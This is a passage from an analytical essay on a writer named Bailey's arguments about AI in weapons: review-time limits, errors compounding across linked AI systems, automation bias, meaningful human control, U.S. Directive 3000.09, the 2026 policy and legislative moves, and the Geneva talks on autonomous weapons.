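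Seven reviewers is a small number for an army, so this does not show that supervision must fail. The same stream of proposals would need 30 reviewers if each review took 90 seconds, and 100 if each took five minutes. Adding reviewers would not shorten the delay before each attack. If a target is visible for only ten seconds, a 20-second review takes too long, however many people are on duty. Bailey's argument is therefore strongest for targets that can be attacked only briefly and for defence against fast weapons.

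The rate in the example is also far above the rates journalists have reported. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the U.S. operation against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If the attacks were evenly spaced, ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent about 14 minutes on each. At that rate, a lack of review would mostly be the result of commanders' staffing decisions.

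Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagement. A legal minimum would make it harder for commanders to shorten reviews a few seconds at a time. But it would not bind rivals, so the incentive behind the race Bailey describes would remain.

### When AI systems feed one another

Bailey's *distributed AI problem* is that AI systems will act on one another's outputs, at every level from a single engagement to national strategy. One program might label vehicles in drone video, a second might infer from the labels that a brigade is moving, and a third might recommend strikes on the road ahead. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and no program catches another's mistake, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The reviewer sees only the final recommendation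 but has to check the outputs of all three programs.

Bailey expects worse than this steady accumulation of errors. The Research Short uses a classification from the mathematician Warren Weaver's 1948 writing on complexity. The path of a single billiard ball is easy to predict, and statistics can describe a table of randomly scattered balls. Systems with many parts that affect one another in organised ways fall between these cases. Such a system may recover from one disturbance, but another may tip it into a quite different state. Bailey puts networks of AI systems in this class and told Hunt that the networks would also include people and ordinary machines.

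Bailey offers no model of how a particular military network would reach a tipping point, so this remains an analogy. Armies were also systems of this kind long before AI, and their staffs passed on one another's mistakes. But when a report took an hour to travel between headquarters, someone had an hour to question it. Placing people between the programs, instead of only at the end, would restore some of that chance, but it would slow down programs that the military bought for their speed.

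### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may just agree with the software, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. The best-known military example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, the analyst Peter Layton wrote in 2025 that Israeli personnel reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after 20 seconds and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. The claims come from six unnamed intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call. The Israeli military says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejects the published figures as baseless.

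Experiments show a more mixed pattern. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former official quoted above, and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft in a simulation, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public who faced no danger, so the study is weak evidence of how tired officers behave. The results do suggest that deference depends on training, which is more encouraging for human supervision than Bailey's argument implies.

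Workload may matter as much as training. The literature review from MINT Lab repeats a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reviewers who receive too much data will click "accept, accept, accept". This warning is a forecast, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

An article in The Cove describes what such a review might feel like. A commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's model at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence score of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to decide. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. The article proposes that units practise several checks, such as requiring a second officer's approval above a set level of risk. The most useful check is for the legal officer to ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence that the unit holds independently of the AI, because this directly tests whether the reviewer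 is adding anything. But a unit that has no independent evidence cannot gather much in 90 seconds.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that meaningful human control requires more than a person who can press a button, and they proposed two conditions for it. The first, *tracking*, requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a tank crew surrenders, for example, the reason for attacking it no longer applies and the weapon should not fire. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

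Neither condition requires a human to approve each shot, and approval alone is not enough to meet either one. An officer who accepts every recommendation after two seconds adds no reasons that the system could respond to, and may not understand the system.

Opacity mainly threatens tracing. A commander who cannot tell when a network is likely to fail lacks the understanding that tracing requires, even if the commander willingly accepts responsibility for the consequences. Opacity also makes tracking hard to verify. A network might hold its fire whenever it sees white cloth. It would then pass every test in which surrendering soldiers wave a white flag, but could still shoot a man who surrenders only by raising his hands.

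A weapon's speed mainly threatens the tracking condition, at least when the weapon relies on a human supervisor to notice changes. If a school bus turns onto the road, the supervisor has a new reason to stop the attack, but the weapon may fire before the supervisor can act. A weapon that reliably recognised the bus and held its fire would meet the condition at any speed.

Limits set in advance can help with both. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack only tanks, within one stretch of open desert, for 30 minutes after a reconnaissance flight has found no civilians there. The commander needs to know how often the network is wrong and what the weapon could hit by mistake, which in this case is very little, but not why the network classifies something as a tank. That knowledge meets much of what tracing requires. The limits also build some of the commander's reasons into the operation,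 and the deadline forces someone to check again before the facts have changed much. Filler defends this kind of control, arguing that a commander who authorises attacks on set categories of target within defined bounds delegates their execution but remains responsible for them.

Bailey's remark about the kill box in The Convergence interview supports the same view. But the example depends largely on its desert setting. In a city, the same weapon could mistake a bus for a tank, and the commander could no longer say that a mistake would hit only sand. Limiting the targets to "enemy fighters" would be an even weaker restriction, because the network would have to judge who is a fighter, and Bailey does not want it to make that judgement. Even in the desert, the limits would not stop the weapon from attacking a tank crew that was trying to surrender.

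Limits on where and how long a weapon operates have an advantage over approving each shot because they take no time during the attack. Competition could still erode them, since a rival could gain by allowing its weapons a larger area or more time. But that is pressure to attack more places for longer, and Bailey's argument from speed does not show that commanders must give in to it.

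## How the position compares with U.S. policy and the international talks

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive's policy section or glossary. In his 2023 essay for general readers, Bailey incorrectly states that the department requires a human in or on the loop for all AI decisions, and he doubts that this requirement can last.

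The Research Short of the same year makes a similar claim and cites an ethics framework for the U.S. intelligence agencies. The framework guides how they acquire and use AI, so it is a poor source for a rule about weapons. The mistake is common. The Pentagon official who told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human had always been in the loop attributed this to Directive 3000.09 itself.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects the same misreading. It says that human judgment requires broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. It also quotes a 2018 U.S. government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

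U.S. policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update to the directive on these weapons, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Under the directive, an officer who sends a drone to hunt tanks in empty desert could exercise appropriate judgment by choosing the place and time, even if nobody watched the drone afterwards.

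The safeguard that Bailey calls unsustainable is therefore weaker on paper than Bailey says. That makes Bailey's worry more serious in one respect, because the Pentagon could remove people from many decisions without changing the text of its policy. But it also means that the policy cannot fail in the way Bailey predicts. The speed of combat could make it impossible to obey a rule that a person must approve every shot, but the policy requires only "appropriate" judgment, and officials can always decide that less judgment has become appropriate. Finding out whether Bailey is right would require looking at how units actually fight.

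### The senior review

The directive's main check on new autonomous weapons is a review by senior officials. Before formal development begins, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. If the military later makes a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, it may have to repeat both steps.

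The first review mostly concerns design and plans. The officials check, for example, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off or ask an operator for input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated what they planned. Their tests must cover an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, and must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers examine the weapon in both reviews.

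Many weapons do not need this review:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that guides itself to a ship an operator has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No | Exempt as local defence against equipment |
| Supervised gun that picks out and fires at people near a base | Yes | The defensive exemption covers only equipment |
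| Drone that hunts any tank of a given model within a set area | Yes | A model of tank is a general class, so no operator has selected the target |
| Separate software that recommends targets to planners | Probably not | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in very large numbers. Bailey's argument from speed is strongest in these cases, and the Pentagon has already accepted that a machine may then fire without waiting for human approval. However, it allows this only against targets such as missiles and drones, and an operator must be able to intervene. Two smaller exemptions cover the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

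The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need." A waiver removes the need for the officials' approval, but the general standard of human judgment still applies. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defense act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary of defense to report each waiver to the congressional defense committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The secretary may put some of this in a classified annex, so the public may learn little about a waiver.

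The directive also requires designers to use technology and data that are open to inspection and audit and "explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an error. This requirement is much closer to Bailey's position than the human-judgment rule is. A strict reading might keep an opaque neural network out of a lethal weapon. But engineers could also claim to comply by explaining how they built and trained the network, even if they couldn't explain why it classified a particular truck as a tank. Bailey's explainability problem concerns explanations of particular classifications like this one.

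The last row of the table may matter most in practice. If software proposes a list of suspected fighters and people attack them with ordinary missiles, no autonomous weapon is involved, so the senior review does not apply. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute think tank told the magazine that this would be a "big change." It would also bring the policy closer to addressing Bailey's distributed AI problem, in which the error starts several programs away from the weapon.

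### Orders and bills of 2026

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department on January 9, 2026, to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. For a time, Anthropic's contract restricted fully autonomous weapons more firmly than the government's own policy did. The company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in these weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March.

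President Trump then signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum is meant to speed up the adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, objected a week later. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host U.S. bases. Those countries might then restrict American access. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack, so the camouflage problem that Browne and Bailey raised could also have diplomatic consequences.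 Gallego also raised a more basic objection, telling NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Bailey makes much the same argument in his Research Short, that AI weapons make war politically easier.

The 90 days ran out on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the public one. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the changes. The secretary must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but does not have to tell the public. There is also disagreement about how much should change. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions.

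The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the human-judgment standard into law. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which it finished on June 10, would require weapons to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." According to Liang, this would involve human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the senior review into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

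This would make Bailey's description of U.S. policy much more accurate, because a weapon that a person must be able to supervise and stop has a human on the loop. Bailey's objection about speed would then apply directly. The draft lists the equipment that supervisors need but, as NOTUS points out, does not specify what counts as adequate judgment. It would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose funding the department has asked to cut by two-thirds.

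The Senate text does not appear to have become law. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July to protest the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its own version later that month by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026) in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. POGO (2026), which monitors government spending and conduct, has described the bill as "almost done." Yet on October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* contains only the House's own documents and no text agreed by both chambers.

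Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by Congress's watchdog on the Defense Department's AI projects, including weapons. Officials said the projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. Directive 3000.09 depends partly on such guidelines because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI.

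The Pentagon is also building an organisation to field these systems faster. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date the command begins operating. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The plan is good evidence of the hurry Bailey describes, but weaker evidence that people are losing control of the decision to fire, because the mission concerns large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, many of which a human pilot can fly remotely.

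### Bailey on treaties and deterrence

If rivals are pushing one another to remove people from decisions, no country can easily solve the problem alone. Bailey has therefore considered international limits several times since 2021, with varying optimism.

The position first appears in the title of the 2021 Homeland Security Today article, which classes weapons with strong AI as weapons of mass destruction. *Strong AI* usually means a machine with general intelligence comparable to a person's. The classification does not necessarily imply a ban, because governments treat different weapons of mass destruction differently. A 1972 treaty forbids countries to possess biological weapons, but several countries keep nuclear weapons and rely largely on the fear of retaliation to prevent their use.

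In the 2023 Research Short, Bailey argued that treaties and export controls could not stop AI weapons from spreading, but that international norms should severely restrict them. These claims are compatible because a norm can limit how a technology is used even when nobody can stop it from spreading. Any country with a chemical industry can make chlorine, for example, but most armies do not use it as a weapon.

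By 2025 Bailey put more weight on agreement between states. In an interview with Diamond Mind that year, Bailey called global consensus the only way to stop the development of these weapons, and mutual deterrence the next best outcome. In August 2025 Bailey considered a treaty, and controls on computer chips or data centers, possible but doubtful. This is slightly more hopeful than the flat "cannot" of 2023, but it may not be a change of mind, since a treaty based on real consensus might stop these weapons even though one that the main military powers reject will not.

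The remarks on deterrence are harder to reconcile with the rest of Bailey's work. Deterrence normally requires each side to know roughly what the other will do if attacked, and Bailey's main complaint about AI weapons is that nobody can know what they will do. One answer comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can work because it "leaves something to chance". A leader may avoid a crisis out of fear that it will get out of hand, and opaque weapons could frighten leaders this way. But this fear deters only people who are deciding whether to start a confrontation, so it would not stop a network of machines from escalating because one program misclassifies another's actions.

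Nuclear deterrence also protects a taboo against any use of nuclear weapons. Armies want AI weapons for everyday fighting, so there may be no comparable taboo for an enemy to fear breaking. Deterrence looks more plausible for an AI system that could disable a country's power grid than for a drone that selects trucks as targets.

The same difference affects controls on computing. Training the most capable AI models takes large data centers full of specialised chips, which governments can find and whose supply they can restrict. Software that recognises tanks needs far less computing power, and once trained it can run on a small chip inside a drone. Controls on data centers could slow the strong AI named in Bailey's 2021 title while barely affecting many of the weapons Bailey opposes today. The norm Bailey proposed in 2023 is a better tool for limiting those weapons.

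### The talks in Geneva

The CCW has banned or limited particular weapons, including lasers designed to blind people. Its members began informal discussions of autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A single government could also block Bailey's preferred solution, global consensus.

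In 2019 the members endorsed a set of guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Bailey would agree, because he has argued that a neural network is not a moral agent. The Pentagon could agree too, since its official placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. The principle attracted wide support partly because it does not specify how much control a person needs to be fairly held responsible. Sparrow and Filler disagree on that question.

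The United States has since moved away from the majority. In November 2025 it was one of five countries that voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, while 156 voted for it. Such resolutions are not binding, but the vote showed that the largest military power was prepared to oppose even a step towards rules.

On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. This outcome makes Bailey's 2025 doubts look reasonable, although the talks did not deadlock completely.

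The United States opposes a binding treaty partly on the grounds of precision. In a 2018 paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, the U.S. government argued that automating how weapons identify and engage targets can help them hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. If so, a ban could lead to more deaths. Officials have also warned that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. It prefers voluntary commitments, such as its 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

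The treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same drone could need an operator's approval one day and attack without it the next, after a software change. A government that obeyed the treaty could not be sure that its rivals did.

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. They doubt that the weapons can tell civilians from fighters, and worry about who would answer for mistakes. The ICRC's 2021 position is narrower. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people, and would limit the targets, duration and area of use of the rest. The first prohibition closely resembles Bailey's argument from opacity. The second would also cover the kill-box gun, which Bailey regards as merely automated.

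The events of 2026 strengthen the case for a treaty in one respect. The president ordered a new version of the U.S. directive within 90 days, and a deputy secretary can waive the directive's review in an emergency. A single government cannot rewrite a treaty that quickly, and leaving one has public consequences. The precision argument also assumes that the weapons will perform in combat as they did in testing. Bailey told the Army podcast that this assumption fails for AI.

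Countries can abandon treaties when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved in 2025 to leave the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia, which had never joined it. The ban had greatly reduced the use of mines for a generation, but the states that left were those that most expected to fight. A treaty on autonomous weapons would come under the same pressure, and its members could also break it by updating their software.
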